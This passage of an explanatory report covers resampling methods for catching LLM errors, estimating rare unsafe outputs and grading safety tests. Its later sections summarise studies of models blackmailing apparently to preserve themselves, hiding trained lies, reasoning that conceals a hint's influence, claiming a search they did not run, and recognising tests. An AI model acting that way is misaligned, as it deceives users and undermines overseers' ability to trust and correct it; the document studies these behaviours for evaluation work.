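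AUROC also doesn't account for how rare errors are. Even if all 500 errors varied across samples, the detector would flag 400 of them along with 950 correct answers, so 70 percent of its warnings would be false.

### Weighing misses against false alarms

The best threshold depends on what mistakes cost. Suppose a person can check a flagged answer for $2 and always corrects it if it is wrong, while each wrong answer the system accepts costs $20. The table applies the bell curves above to several thresholds.

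| Right answers flagged | All answers flagged | Wrong, among flagged | Wrong, among accepted | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | – | 5.0% | $10,000 |
| 2% | 327 | 42% | 3.8% | $7,920 |
| 10% | 1,175 | 19% | 3.1% | $7,850 |
| 30% | 3,161 | 10% | 2.8% | $10,100 |
| All | 10,000 | 5% | – | $20,000 |

Flagging 10 percent of the right answers is the cheapest of these options by a small margin. A stricter threshold can't bring the error rate among accepted answers below about 2.6 percent (250/9,750), because it flags self-consistent errors at no higher a rate than right answers. If an accepted error costs more than 39 times as much as a check, checking every answer is therefore cheaper than using the detector.

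The tester has to estimate these rates from a sample. If 9 of 300 accepted answers are wrong, the 95 percent interval for the error rate is 1.6 to 5.6 percent. Those 300 should be new cases, because a threshold usually looks better on the cases used to choose it.

The tester also needs to repeat the check when the model changes. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, warn that providers sometimes update hosted models without notice. If a new version is more consistent but no more accurate, the old threshold will flag fewer of its errors. A sudden change in the share of flagged answers suggests an update, and measuring that share requires no labels. But the share can stay the same while the error rate rises, so the tester should still occasionally label a few accepted answers.

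### Thresholds with a guarantee

*Conformal* methods choose the threshold by a rule that comes with a statistical guarantee. Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, use one to decide when a model should say "I don't know". Their system counts how many extra draws match the model's answer and abstains if the count is below a threshold. The tester tries the thresholds on n labeled questions and picks the lowest one that satisfies

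(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

where k is the number of wrong answers the system would accept and α is the highest error rate the tester will tolerate. With 99 labeled questions and an α of 5 percent, the threshold can let through at most four wrong answers. With fewer than 19 questions, no threshold qualifies and the system has to abstain every time.

The rule guarantees that, on average, the system will answer at most a share α of all questions wrongly. The error rate among the questions it answers can be higher. A system that abstains on 80 percent of questions and answers 5 percent wrongly meets a 5 percent limit, although a quarter of its answers are wrong. The guarantee is also an average over possible sets of labeled questions, so an unlucky set can produce a threshold at which the system exceeds the limit. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues describe stricter versions that make this unlikely.

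The guarantee holds despite self-consistent errors because the labeled questions include them, but the system has to abstain more often to meet it. To answer at most 1 percent of the 10,000 questions wrongly, the hypothetical system would have to abstain on more than 60 percent.

In tests with Google's Gemini Pro, the researchers set a 10 percent error limit for puzzles about when a person could have visited a place. With 3,200 labeled questions and a score based on counting matches, the model answered 6.5 percent of questions wrong and abstained on 11 percent. When the score was the probability of the answer's text, it answered 8.4 percent wrong and abstained on 22 percent. On trivia questions with short answers, the two scores did about equally well. A program graded the puzzle answers, and the researchers estimate that the true error rate could be up to 5 percentage points higher than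 the measured rate.

Li, Magesh and Veeravalli (2025), in *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing*, offer a different guarantee, which limits false alarms. Their method combines several disagreement scores by comparing each one with the scores of questions that the model is known to answer correctly:

p = (1 + number of those questions with a score at least as high) / (1 + number of those questions)

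If 19 of 999 such questions score at least as high as the new one, p is 0.02. A simple rule that raised an alarm whenever any of four scores had a p below 0.10 would produce too many false alarms, since each score gets its own chance to cause one. The method therefore sorts the four values and uses stricter cutoffs. For a false-alarm limit of 10 percent, it flags the question if the smallest p is at most about 0.012, the second smallest at most 0.024, the third at most 0.036, or the largest at most 0.048. (A further safety margin lowers these slightly.)

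With enough labeled questions, this keeps the false-alarm rate below the limit with high probability, but it does not limit missed errors. The invented detector would meet a 10 percent false-alarm limit, and 3.1 percent of the answers it accepted would still be wrong.

In tests on Llama 2 13B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and DeepSeek-v2-Lite, the method caught 57 to 71 percent of the problem questions in a conversational set and 82 to 91 percent in a trivia set, at a false-alarm rate of 10 percent. The guarantee doesn't cover these results, because the researchers adjusted the cutoffs by experiment to reach the 10 percent rate. They also note that 1,000 labeled questions are too few for a strong guarantee. Their labels made detection easier, because a question counted as safe only if at least 18 of 20 sampled answers matched the reference answer. Questions that the model usually got right but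 sometimes got wrong therefore counted as problems, and disagreement among the answers is good at finding those.

Both guarantees assume that the labeled and new questions are *exchangeable*, meaning roughly that they come from the same source in no particular order. The assumption fails if users start asking about a new subject or the provider changes the model. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) cautions against quoting such bounds without stating this assumption.

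### Why a consistent judge isn't enough

Having another model label hundreds of answers is faster than checking them by hand, but a model can give the same verdict each time and still be biased. Norman and colleagues tested 21 models as judges that compare pairs of answers. Among the 16 that judged the same pairs repeatedly, Qwen 3 8B was the most consistent, with a test–retest reliability of 0.992. But it chose the answer in the same position about 69 percent of the time, while a judge that ignored position would have chosen each position equally often.

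On JudgeBench, a set of 350 pairs with objectively correct labels, Qwen 3 8B matched the labels 64.5 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent for guessing. Claude Opus 4.6 matched them 95.6 percent of the time and showed almost no position bias. Repeating the verdicts wouldn't have shown which judge was better. The researchers ran all the judges at temperature zero, which favors repeatable verdicts, and turned off built-in reasoning in models that had it.

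Even an accurate judge can give poor labels when errors are rare. If a judge mislabels 5 percent of the 10,000 answers in the example, it correctly marks 475 of the 500 errors as wrong, but it also marks 475 right answers as wrong, so half of its "wrong" labels are mistakes.

A judge may also make the same errors it is supposed to find. In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026) gave GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 questions from finance exams and financial reports. They changed each question in up to ten ways, such as rewording it, reordering the options or adding irrelevant text, and measured how consistent the models' answers were. Despite the title, neither model graded anyone else's answers.

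Of 2,014 wrong answers, 1,213 (60 percent) had a consistency of at least 0.8. In 78 percent of those cases, the model gave the same wrong answer to every version. Accepting only answers at or above that threshold would have kept 90 percent of all answers and lowered the error rate from 8.7 to 5.8 percent. That reduction is useful, but most of the wrong answers would still have been accepted.

A judge without an answer key usually has to work out the answer itself, so if it makes the same mistake every time, it will approve that mistake every time. Using a judge from another company only partly helps. On 4,264 items that both models answered, they shared 159 highly consistent errors, about 3.5 times the number expected if their mistakes were independent. Some of that excess reflects questions that are hard for any model, but the judge would still miss those errors.

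The labels therefore need to come from an answer key, reliable records or qualified people. A judge model can label more cases once a tester has measured its error rate against such labels on the same kind of question.

### What to do with a flagged answer

The simplest response to a warning is to abstain, which leaves the user without an answer. In the 10,000-answer example, abstaining withholds 225 wrong answers and 950 right ones. That is worthwhile for drug doses but not for film recommendations.

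Looking up evidence can supply one. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that agreement with a well-sourced record is stronger evidence than agreement among samples from one model. But if the system looks things up only after a warning, it will miss the 225 self-consistent errors that the detector accepts. When searching takes few resources and misconceptions about the subject are common, it is better to look up evidence for every answer.

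A person can handle cases that a search can't settle. Reviewing every flagged answer takes about five checks for each error found, and a reviewer who sees mostly false alarms may become less careful. Mixing in some randomly chosen accepted answers helps, because the reviewer can't otherwise estimate how many errors the detector misses.

The system can also generate a new answer. Watts and Sokol, in *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs*, have several checkers, each a separate draw from a model, vote on every output. If too few approve, the generator tries again, and this continues until an output passes. The share of bad outputs among those that pass is

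b × P(bad) / [b × P(bad) + (1 − b) × P(good)]

where b is the share of bad outputs before checking, and P(bad) and P(good) are the chances that a bad or a good output gets enough votes.

In one test, GPT-4o-mini gave a wrong answer 62 percent of the time after a user told it that its correct answer to a mathematics problem was wrong. Checkers approved 73 percent of good outputs and 21 percent of bad ones. With six checkers, the failure rate fell to 15.6 percent, at 6.6 times the cost of a single output. In another test, an older GPT-3.5 chatbot revealed a secret password in 22 percent of its replies to one attack, and checking reduced this to 3.2 percent. The paper says four of the six checkers had to approve, but its predicted failure rates (15.5 and 2.2 percent) match its formula only if three approvals were enough. Requiring four would lower the first prediction to 3.7 percent.

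Watts and Sokol prove that adding checkers can make failures as rare as desired if the output with the highest approval rate is safe. If checkers instead approve a wrong answer 80 percent of the time and the right one 60 percent of the time, requiring 70 approvals out of 100 will pass about 99 percent of the wrong answers and under 3 percent of the right ones. They estimate that a failure rate of one in a trillion would take 109 to 160 times the resources needed for a single output. That estimate comes from small samples of outputs for two prompts, so it can't rule out a rare bad output that checkers would often approve.

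Regeneration also requires the model to produce a good answer sometimes. If every draw repeats the same error, the loop will continue until the checkers approve that error, so the system needs a limit on attempts.

### Warnings in tasks with many steps

Replacing a flagged answer can also make it worse. Sethi expresses the trade-off as a condition for when a replacement is worth making:

e × r − (1 − e) × h > c

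Here e is the share of flagged answers that are wrong, r is the chance that a replacement corrects a wrong answer, h is the chance that it spoils a right one, and c is the cost of the attempt, measured as a fraction of the value of a right answer. Suppose r is 50 percent, h is 10 percent, and the system replaces all 1,175 flagged answers in the example. It will correct about 112 errors and spoil 95 right answers, for a net gain of only 17 right answers. AUROC doesn't determine r, h or c, so a detector can rank errors perfectly and still lead to no improvement.

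Sethi tested this with *agents*, systems that choose a series of actions to complete a task. Qwen2.5-3B had to find, move and examine objects in a simulated house described in text. Before each action, a verifier asked for the next step in three other wordings and replaced the action if fewer than half of the replies matched it. Average agreement over a task separated successes from failures almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.990. Yet the agent completed the same 11 of 30 tasks with the verifier as without it. In a larger run, both versions completed the same 33 of 90 attempts, and the version with the verifier used 4.3 times as many calls.

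An average over the whole task is available only at the end. A user can use it to decide which finished runs to distrust, but it doesn't show which step went wrong or what the agent should have done instead.

The experiment doesn't show that acting on warnings is useless, because nobody recorded how often the verifier replaced an action. Sethi did record this in a second experiment with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Three verifiers made no replacements on 60 mathematics problems, so that part didn't test whether replacing actions helps. In the simulated house, they replaced between 1.3 and 4.3 percent of actions, and success rose from 86.7 percent to between 90 and 91.7 percent. Voting among two to four draws, with no verifier, reached 93.3 percent. Differences this small could be due to chance.

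The benefit of replacing wrong answers is harder to detect in a more accurate model. DeepSeek got only 4 of the 60 mathematics problems wrong, so replacing its wrong answers could improve at most four results, too few for a standard significance test, which needs at least six. Sethi recommends counting the initial errors before running such a comparison, and reporting how often the system intervened.

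False alarms are also more likely in long tasks. If a detector wrongly flags 10 percent of correct steps, a flawless 20-step task has an 88 percent chance of at least one false alarm, assuming the steps are independent. To keep that chance at 10 percent, the detector can flag only about 0.5 percent of correct steps, and the stricter threshold this requires will miss more real errors.

A warning may also come after the damage is done. Sethi cites work by Mehta in which voting added at most 2 percentage points for agents on multi-step tasks, because they had already acted on early mistakes. If an agent deletes a file at step 3, a warning at step 8 comes too late to prevent the deletion. Developers can save copies the agent can restore, and require approval before any action it can't undo.

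## Estimating how often a model behaves unsafely

Safety testers also sample many outputs from the same prompt, but they measure how often a model does something harmful rather than whether its answers disagree. A model that refuses a dangerous request 99 times out of 100 is highly consistent, but the one remaining reply can still cause harm.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, define the *elicitation probability* of a prompt as the probability that one draw on it shows a specified behavior. A tester can estimate it as the share of draws that show the behavior. If the elicitation probability is p and the draws are independent, the chance of seeing the behavior at least once in n draws is

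1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Elicitation probability | 3 draws | 100 draws | 10,000 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 27% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 3% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 10% | over 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 0.03% | 1% | 63% |

If a model behaves unsafely in 1 percent of its responses to a prompt, a test that samples three responses will miss the behavior about 97 percent of the time. But if users send that prompt 100,000 times, we should expect about 1,000 unsafe responses.

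### What a clean record rules out

If a behavior never occurs in n draws, the 95 percent upper bound on its probability is about 3/n. The bound is therefore about 3 percent after 100 draws without the behavior, and lowering it to one in a million takes about three million such draws.

The bound covers only the prompt, settings and model version that the tester used. For bounding the average rate over many prompts, one draw on each of 3,000 randomly chosen prompts is better than 100 draws on each of 30, because draws on the same prompt tend to give similar results (the design effect).

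Drawing repeatedly from each prompt shows how failures are distributed across prompts. Suppose a model fails 1 percent of the time on average over 1,000 prompts. It might fail 1 percent of the time on every prompt, or every time on ten prompts and never on the rest. One draw per prompt gives about ten failures either way. With 100 draws per prompt, about 630 prompts show at least one failure in the first case, but only ten do in the second. A developer could fix the model's replies to those ten prompts one by one, but in the first case a user could get a harmful reply to any prompt by asking repeatedly.

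### Shallow and deep tests

In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) gave 876 harmful requests to Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Qwen 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures from 0 to 1. A judge model labeled each of the 70,080 replies as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18 to 28 percent of the requests received more than one label across their 20 replies.

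A single draw from Llama 3.1 8B matched the majority label of the 20 draws 92.5 percent of the time, so it misclassified about 7.5 percent of the requests. A draw matched the majority for its temperature 98.7 percent of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3 percent at temperature 1. When Larsen pooled the temperatures, using three draws raised the match to 95.1 percent and using ten raised it to 97.8 percent.

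However, the majority label is the wrong target if even one harmful reply matters. When a model complies in 10 percent of draws, the majority of three draws is a refusal 97 percent of the time. Larsen's measure would count that label as correct, although there is a 27 percent chance that at least one of the three replies is harmful.

Much of the instability came from requests whose harmfulness is debatable. Fewer than 16 of the 20 replies had the same label for 89 percent of the 112 requests involving copyrighted material, compared with none of the 15 requests about self-harm.

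*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) compared shallow and deep testing of GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3N E4B on about 90 prompts from the safety benchmark AIR-BENCH 2024. With three draws per prompt at temperature zero, GPT-OSS scored 0.989 out of 1 and Gemma scored 0.978. With 100 draws per prompt, GPT-OSS failed in 7.8 percent of draws and Gemma in 19.5 percent.

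Depth can't explain the contrast, contrary to Broadwater's account, because extra draws make an average more precise but don't systematically lower it. Part of the difference comes from scoring. The shallow score gives half credit to a reply that neither clearly refuses nor gives directly harmful instructions, while the deep failure rate counts it as a full failure. Scoring the deep draws by the shallow rule gives about 0.92 for GPT-OSS and 0.88 for Gemma, still well below the shallow scores. The remaining gap is unlikely to be due to chance, so something else probably differed between the two tests.

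Taking more draws per prompt reduces the share of prompts with no observed failures. A companion paper on the same four models, Broadwater's *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026), reports that 81.7 percent of prompt-and-model pairs had no failures in three draws, but some of these pairs failed when Broadwater took more. Three draws were still enough to show that the models often failed, since the average failure rate was 14.4 percent. For most prompts, the estimated failure rate settled after about 20 to 50 draws. That is too few to detect rare behavior reliably, because 50 draws will miss a behavior that occurs in 0.1 percent of outputs 95 percent of the time.

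The comparison between models also depends on what counts as a failure. The table shows failure rates from Broadwater's 100-draw test.

| What counts as a failure | Gemma 3N E4B | GPT-OSS-20B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful content | 5.4% | 1.3% | 4.2 |
| Harmful content or no clear refusal | 19.5% | 1.7% | 11.4 |
| Either of these, or incoherent text | 19.5% | 7.8% | 2.5 |

Broadwater multiplies these rates by the number of queries to predict how many incidents will occur, which gives about 19,500 incidents per 100,000 queries for Gemma under the broadest definition. This prediction applies only if all the prompts users send are like those in the test.

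In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sampled 10,000 replies to each of 313 harmful requests. When Llama 3.1 8B always took the most likely token, it gave a harmful reply to 1.6 percent of the requests. With 10,000 random draws, it gave at least one harmful reply to 74.0 percent. For Olmo 3 7B, the share rose from 0.3 to 17.9 percent. The ranking of models also changed with the number of draws. Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful replies to fewer requests than Qwen2.5 7B at first, but to more after about 1,000 draws per request.

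This test required more than three million replies from each model. To reduce the cost, Angell and colleagues use *importance sampling*, in which they draw from an altered copy of the model that produces harmful replies more often. They then weight each reply as Park and Cho weight their steered draws, by the ratio of its original probability to its altered one:

estimate = (1/k) × Σ h(x) × p(x)/q(x)

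Here k is the number of draws, h(x) is 1 if reply x is harmful and 0 otherwise, and p(x) and q(x) are the probabilities of x under the original model and the altered copy.

The method gave estimates close to those from ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer draws. Five hundred draws were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. The method requires access to the model's weights, and it can underestimate the probability of harmful replies if the original model produces some that the altered copy rarely writes. Angell and colleagues also found that harmless rewording could change a request's probability of eliciting a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one wording may not apply to another.

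### When the grader creates the failures

Nobody can read millions of replies, so testers rely on programs to grade them. If a program wrongly flags a share f of harmless replies, and its mistakes are independent, the chance that it wrongly flags at least one of n harmless replies is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. If f is 1 percent, the program would flag 39.5 percent of requests sampled 50 times each and 63 percent of those sampled 100 times, even if the model never produced anything harmful.

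With 10,000 draws, a false-positive rate of about one in 7,400 would alone produce the 74 percent that Angell and colleagues found for Llama 3.1 8B. False alarms probably don't explain the whole result, because the same grader flagged only 17.9 percent of requests for Olmo. If the grader is equally accurate on both models, its false-positive rate can't be much above one in 50,000.

In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) measured how much the choice of grader matters. They sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 7B without rewording or tricks, sampled 100 replies to each at temperature 0.8, and counted a request as a failure if any reply was judged harmful.

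| Grader | Requests with at least one failure |
|---|---|
| Keyword matching | 100% |
| Classifier trained on human preferences | 80% |
| Qwen3 30B, following written criteria | 50% |
| Informal review by a person | about 42% |

The keyword rule counted every reply without a listed refusal phrase as a failure, and some of these replies were incoherent text that repeated words from the request. The human review was subjective, so its 42 percent is a rough estimate. Still, all three automatic graders had found no failures when each of the same requests was sampled once. Repeated sampling therefore probably revealed real failures, and the looser graders overcounted them.

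False positives distort an average rate less, because each one adds only a single reply to the count. Nguyen and colleagues give the relationship as

observed rate = s × p + f × (1 − p)

where p is the true rate of harmful replies and s is the share of them that the grader catches. Suppose p is 0.1 percent, s is 90 percent and f is 1 percent. The observed rate is then 1.09 percent, and 92 percent of the flagged replies are false alarms.

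A tester who knows s and f can solve this equation for p, but a small error in f has a large effect when the behavior is rare. In this example, using 0.9 percent for f instead of 1 percent would double the estimate of p. Having a person check every flagged reply is usually better. With 10,000 draws, the reviewer would read about 109 replies, nine of them harmful. The reviewer should also check some unflagged replies, since the grader missed one harmful reply.

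Actual false-positive rates can be far higher than 1 percent. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) reports a judge model that flagged 61 to 70 percent of replies to harmless requests. On harmful requests, the share of replies it flagged almost exactly matched the share of requests the models didn't refuse, so it was apparently detecting non-refusal rather than harm. Including harmless requests in a test exposes this problem.

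Two judges can also agree on how often models refuse harmless requests but disagree on how often they comply with harmful ones. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) compared Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 32B as judges. Their measurements had a correlation of 0.990 for refusals but only 0.356 for compliance.

A grader's own randomness can look like instability in the model. Larsen found 154 requests to which Qwen 2.5 7B gave exactly the same reply five times at temperature zero. The judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, ran at its default temperature of 1 and gave those identical replies different labels on nine of the requests.

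### Forecasting behavior too rare to observe

Even with an accurate grader, a test of 1,000 prompts will probably miss the most dangerous prompt among the 100,000 that users later send. Jones and colleagues forecast how dangerous that prompt will be from the highest elicitation probabilities in the test. Their method has five steps:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of each test prompt.
2. Convert it to an *elicitation score*, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
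3. Take the ten highest scores and work out how rare each one is. Among 1,000 prompts, the highest is a one-in-1,000 score and the tenth highest is a one-in-100 score.
4. Fit a straight line, score = a + b × ln N, where one prompt in N has a score at least that high.
5. Extend the line to the number of prompts expected in use, and convert the resulting score back to a probability.

Suppose the fitted line passes through a probability of 0.01 percent for the one-in-100 prompt and 0.1 percent for the one-in-1,000 prompt. Each tenfold increase in the number of prompts then raises the score by 0.288.

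| Number of prompts | Elicitation score | Forecast for the most dangerous prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −2.22 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | −1.93 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | −1.65 | 0.6% |
| 100,000 | −1.36 | 2.1% |

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with unusually large values, gives the reason to expect a straight line. The largest values from many distributions follow one of three standard patterns, and one of these, the Gumbel distribution, gives a straight line here. Jones and colleagues argue only informally that elicitation scores should follow this pattern, so the main support for the method is how well its forecasts work.

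The same line can predict how many prompts will exceed a given elicitation probability and how likely the behavior is to occur at least once across all prompts. This overall risk can be high even if the behavior is unlikely on every individual prompt. With 10,000 prompts that each have a 0.01 percent chance of eliciting the behavior, it has a 63 percent chance of occurring at least once.

To test the forecasts, the researchers had a model write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 requests for dangerous technical information. They used test sets of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both. For most of these tests, they read the probability of one particular harmful output directly from the model, which is much faster than repeated sampling.

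The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time, and 86 percent of the time when researchers used 900 prompts to forecast for 90,000. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 orders of magnitude for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. If the 72 percent and the average error cover the same forecasts, the other 28 percent must have missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average. The method underestimated the risk 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for the simpler method.

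Jones and colleagues also forecast how likely Claude 3.5 Sonnet was, on multiple-choice questions, to choose answers about gaining power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. Their forecasts were off by an average of 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the bell curve.

A smaller test with Claude 3.5 Haiku used repeated sampling, with 100 or 500 draws per prompt, to estimate elicitation probabilities. Forecasts for up to 10,000 prompts had an average error of 0.17 orders of magnitude, compared with 0.47 when assuming that the highest probability in the test set would remain the highest.

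Sampling noise can bias the method, which uses only the highest estimates. Suppose 1,000 prompts all have an elicitation probability of 1 percent. With 100 draws each, about 18 of them will show the behavior four or more times by chance. The ten highest estimates will then all be at least 4 percent, which is at least four times the true value. Taking new draws on the highest-scoring prompts and fitting only to those draws would remove this bias. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) suggests that more precise estimates of individual probabilities could improve the forecasts.

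The method also assumes that test prompts and real prompts come from the same distribution. A forecast from ordinary conversations won't hold for attackers who adapt their prompts to the model, or for users who find new uses for it. Jones and colleagues didn't test such changes. They tested forecasts only up to about 1,000 times the size of the test set, so a forecast for billions of queries would extrapolate much further than they tested.

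### Replaying real conversations

Reusing past conversations can make test prompts resemble real ones. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, did this at OpenAI with about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations. They kept each conversation up to a user's message, had a new model write the next reply, and used the share of replies that showed a type of misbehavior to predict how often it would occur after release. Real conversations also look less like tests, which matters because some models recognize when someone is testing them.

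The researchers compared predictions with later rates for 20 kinds of misbehavior in GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The predictions were generally within a factor of two to five of the actual rates, with a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Part of that correlation probably arises because some kinds of misbehavior are always more common than others. For GPT-5.4, the predictions were no better on average than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. The predictions were better than that assumption for 8 of the 11 kinds whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

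The largest error for GPT-5.4 was 21-fold, for cases where the model used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulated and real software, not from changes in what users asked. Without the software differences, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold, which suggests that the shared-distribution assumption can hold fairly well from one release to the next. Public conversations from 2023 and 2024 gave less accurate predictions, with an average error of 2.4-fold compared with 1.75-fold for recent conversations.

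The same AI graders scored the replies before and after release. A consistent grading mistake would therefore affect both rates, and the predictions could look accurate even if both rates were wrong.

Simulations will still usually miss very rare failures. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10 percent chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more often and correcting for it afterward. But this won't reveal failures that depend on a new model's abilities or tools if nothing in the old conversations would lead the model to use them.

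## Telling deliberate misbehavior from error

Counting unsafe outputs shows how often a model misbehaves, but not whether it does so deliberately. The difference matters because supplying a missing fact can correct an honest error, but may not help when a model misleads people to serve a goal, since the model may already have the fact.

Resampling alone doesn't distinguish deliberate misbehavior from error. A model can repeat a lie across samples as consistently as it repeats a misconception. If the lie depends on the path the reasoning takes, it can also vary as much as a confabulation.

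In an invented example, a tester has 100 wrong answers, of which 60 are confabulations, 30 are misconceptions and 10 are lies. The tester draws ten more answers to each question, and all ten agree for 3 of the confabulations and 27 of the misconceptions. The table shows what the tester could learn from agreement if all ten also agreed for 8 of the 10 lies, and if they agreed for only 1.

| How the model lies | Lies among unanimous answers | Lies among varying answers |
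|---|---|---|
| Mostly the same way each time | 8 of 38 (21%) | 2 of 62 (3%) |
| Mostly in some draws only | 1 of 31 (3%) | 9 of 69 (13%) |

Agreement among samples is evidence of lying if the model repeats its lies more consistently than its honest errors, and evidence against lying if it repeats them less consistently. A tester therefore has to know how stable the model's lies are before interpreting the agreement. Even the group of wrong answers with the higher share of lies consists mostly of honest errors.

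Experiments have produced both lies that a model tells consistently across samples and lies that appear in only some of them. For *Did you lie?*, a UK AI Security Institute study, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) trained 13 models to hide something, such as an assumption that the user is a woman. They dropped a fourteenth because it didn't lie consistently enough. For *The Point of No Return*, Merrill and Srivastava (2026) put models in situations that reward deception and kept only the situations in which repeated draws gave both honest and deceptive responses. Because each study selected for one kind of lie, neither shows which kind is more common.

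### Resampling from inside the reasoning

Reasoning models write out their reasoning before they answer. A tester can cut that text off after any sentence and sample many continuations from there. If the outcomes change when a sentence is included, that sentence probably influenced them.

Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, applied this to a test scenario in which models blackmail someone, apparently to preserve themselves. They collected 20 chains of reasoning that led to blackmail from each of four models, including DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3 235B, and drew 100 continuations for each sentence. To measure a sentence's effect, they followed three steps:

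1. Cut the text just before the sentence and let the model continue.
2. Keep the continuations in which the model writes something with a different meaning in that place.
3. Compare their outcomes with the outcomes when the original sentence is present.

Models often bring back an idea a few sentences after losing it. A stricter version therefore removes the idea each time it returns, and uses only continuations from which it is completely absent. The effect is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* between the two sets of outcomes:

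D = Σ p′(a) × ln[p′(a)/p(a)]

Here p(a) is the probability of outcome a with the sentence and p′(a) is its probability without the idea. The outcomes include explicit blackmail, veiled threats and accepting the situation. D is 0 if removing the idea doesn't change these probabilities.

Some chains contained declarations such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations". These stopped reappearing after about one to four removals, and D was only about 0.001 to 0.003. If half of the continuations ended in blackmail, a D of 0.002 would correspond to a change of about 3 percentage points. Sentences that set out a plan had larger effects. Macar and colleagues suggest that the declarations were rationalizations more than causes.

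Someone who read only one of these chains might have concluded that the declaration revealed the model's motive. Resampling is good evidence against that conclusion, but it doesn't rule out self-preservation as a cause, because a cause can affect the model's behavior without appearing in the text.

In another experiment, the same researchers gave DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-14B multiple-choice questions with a hint, such as a remark that a professor favored a particular wrong answer. On 40 questions, the hint raised the share of sampled responses giving the hinted answer by at least 10 percentage points. For each of these questions, the researchers took a chain of thought that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint, pasted its opening sentences into a prompt with no hint, and sampled 100 continuations. The more sentences they pasted, the more often the model chose the hinted answer. The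 rise was usually gradual, so the hint had apparently biased many small steps. The model's reasoning left out something that had influenced the answer, but this kind of bias doesn't require any intention to mislead.

Merrill and Srivastava looked for the point at which a chain of reasoning becomes likely to end in deception. They drew 50 continuations after a given sentence k and calculated

p(k) = deceptive continuations / all continuations

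They define a deceptive *commitment juncture* as a sentence that raises this share by more than 0.3. If 12 of 50 continuations are deceptive before a sentence and 31 of 50 after it, the share rises from 0.24 to 0.62 and the sentence qualifies. The difference between two such estimates has a standard error of at most 0.10, so chance alone would rarely produce a jump that large. They likewise treat a sentence that lowers the share by more than 0.3 as committing the chain to honesty.

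| Model | Deceptive chains with a jump toward deception | Honest chains with a jump toward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill Qwen-7B | 58.2% | 21.2% |
| R1-Distill Llama-8B | 40.6% | 34.1% |
| R1-Distill Qwen-14B | 26.1% | 36.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 16.0% | 71.0% |

The researchers found no single sentence that made so large a difference in the other deceptive chains. Honest chains also have sudden jumps, and for two of the four models they have them more often than deceptive chains. A jump therefore marks a decision, whether honest or dishonest.

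The labels don't establish intent either, because a program assigned them from the facts of each situation. In one situation, a guide who can see a whole maze directs someone who can't, and earns money for each instruction. The program labels any move off the shortest path as deceptive, so a model that misread the maze would get the same label as one that prolonged the route for money.

Honest mistakes probably don't explain everything. Merrill and Srivastava identified a small group of attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of a text to another. Altering heads chosen in one situation also suppressed deceptive commitment in the other situations, which would be surprising if the models were making unrelated mistakes in each one. But the shared mechanism could be a tendency to follow incentives, without any plan to make someone believe something false.

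Resampling within the reasoning also depends on variation between continuations. If a model deceives in every continuation, whatever it has written so far, no sentence can raise the rate of deception, so the method reveals least about the lies a model tells most consistently.

### Scoring below chance

Forensic psychologists can test whether someone is faking a disability such as memory loss by asking multiple-choice questions. Someone who doesn't know the answers should score about as well as a random guesser, so a much lower score suggests that the person recognizes the right answers and avoids them.

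On 100 four-option questions, a guesser gets 25 right on average. The chance of getting 15 or fewer is

P = Σ C(100, k) × 0.25ᵏ × 0.75¹⁰⁰⁻ᵏ, summed over k = 0 to 15

which is about 1 percent.

The test needs 100 different questions rather than 100 samples from one question, because a model with a misconception could get every sample wrong without knowing the right answer. Even then, an honest model could score below chance if the questions were chosen to target common misconceptions.

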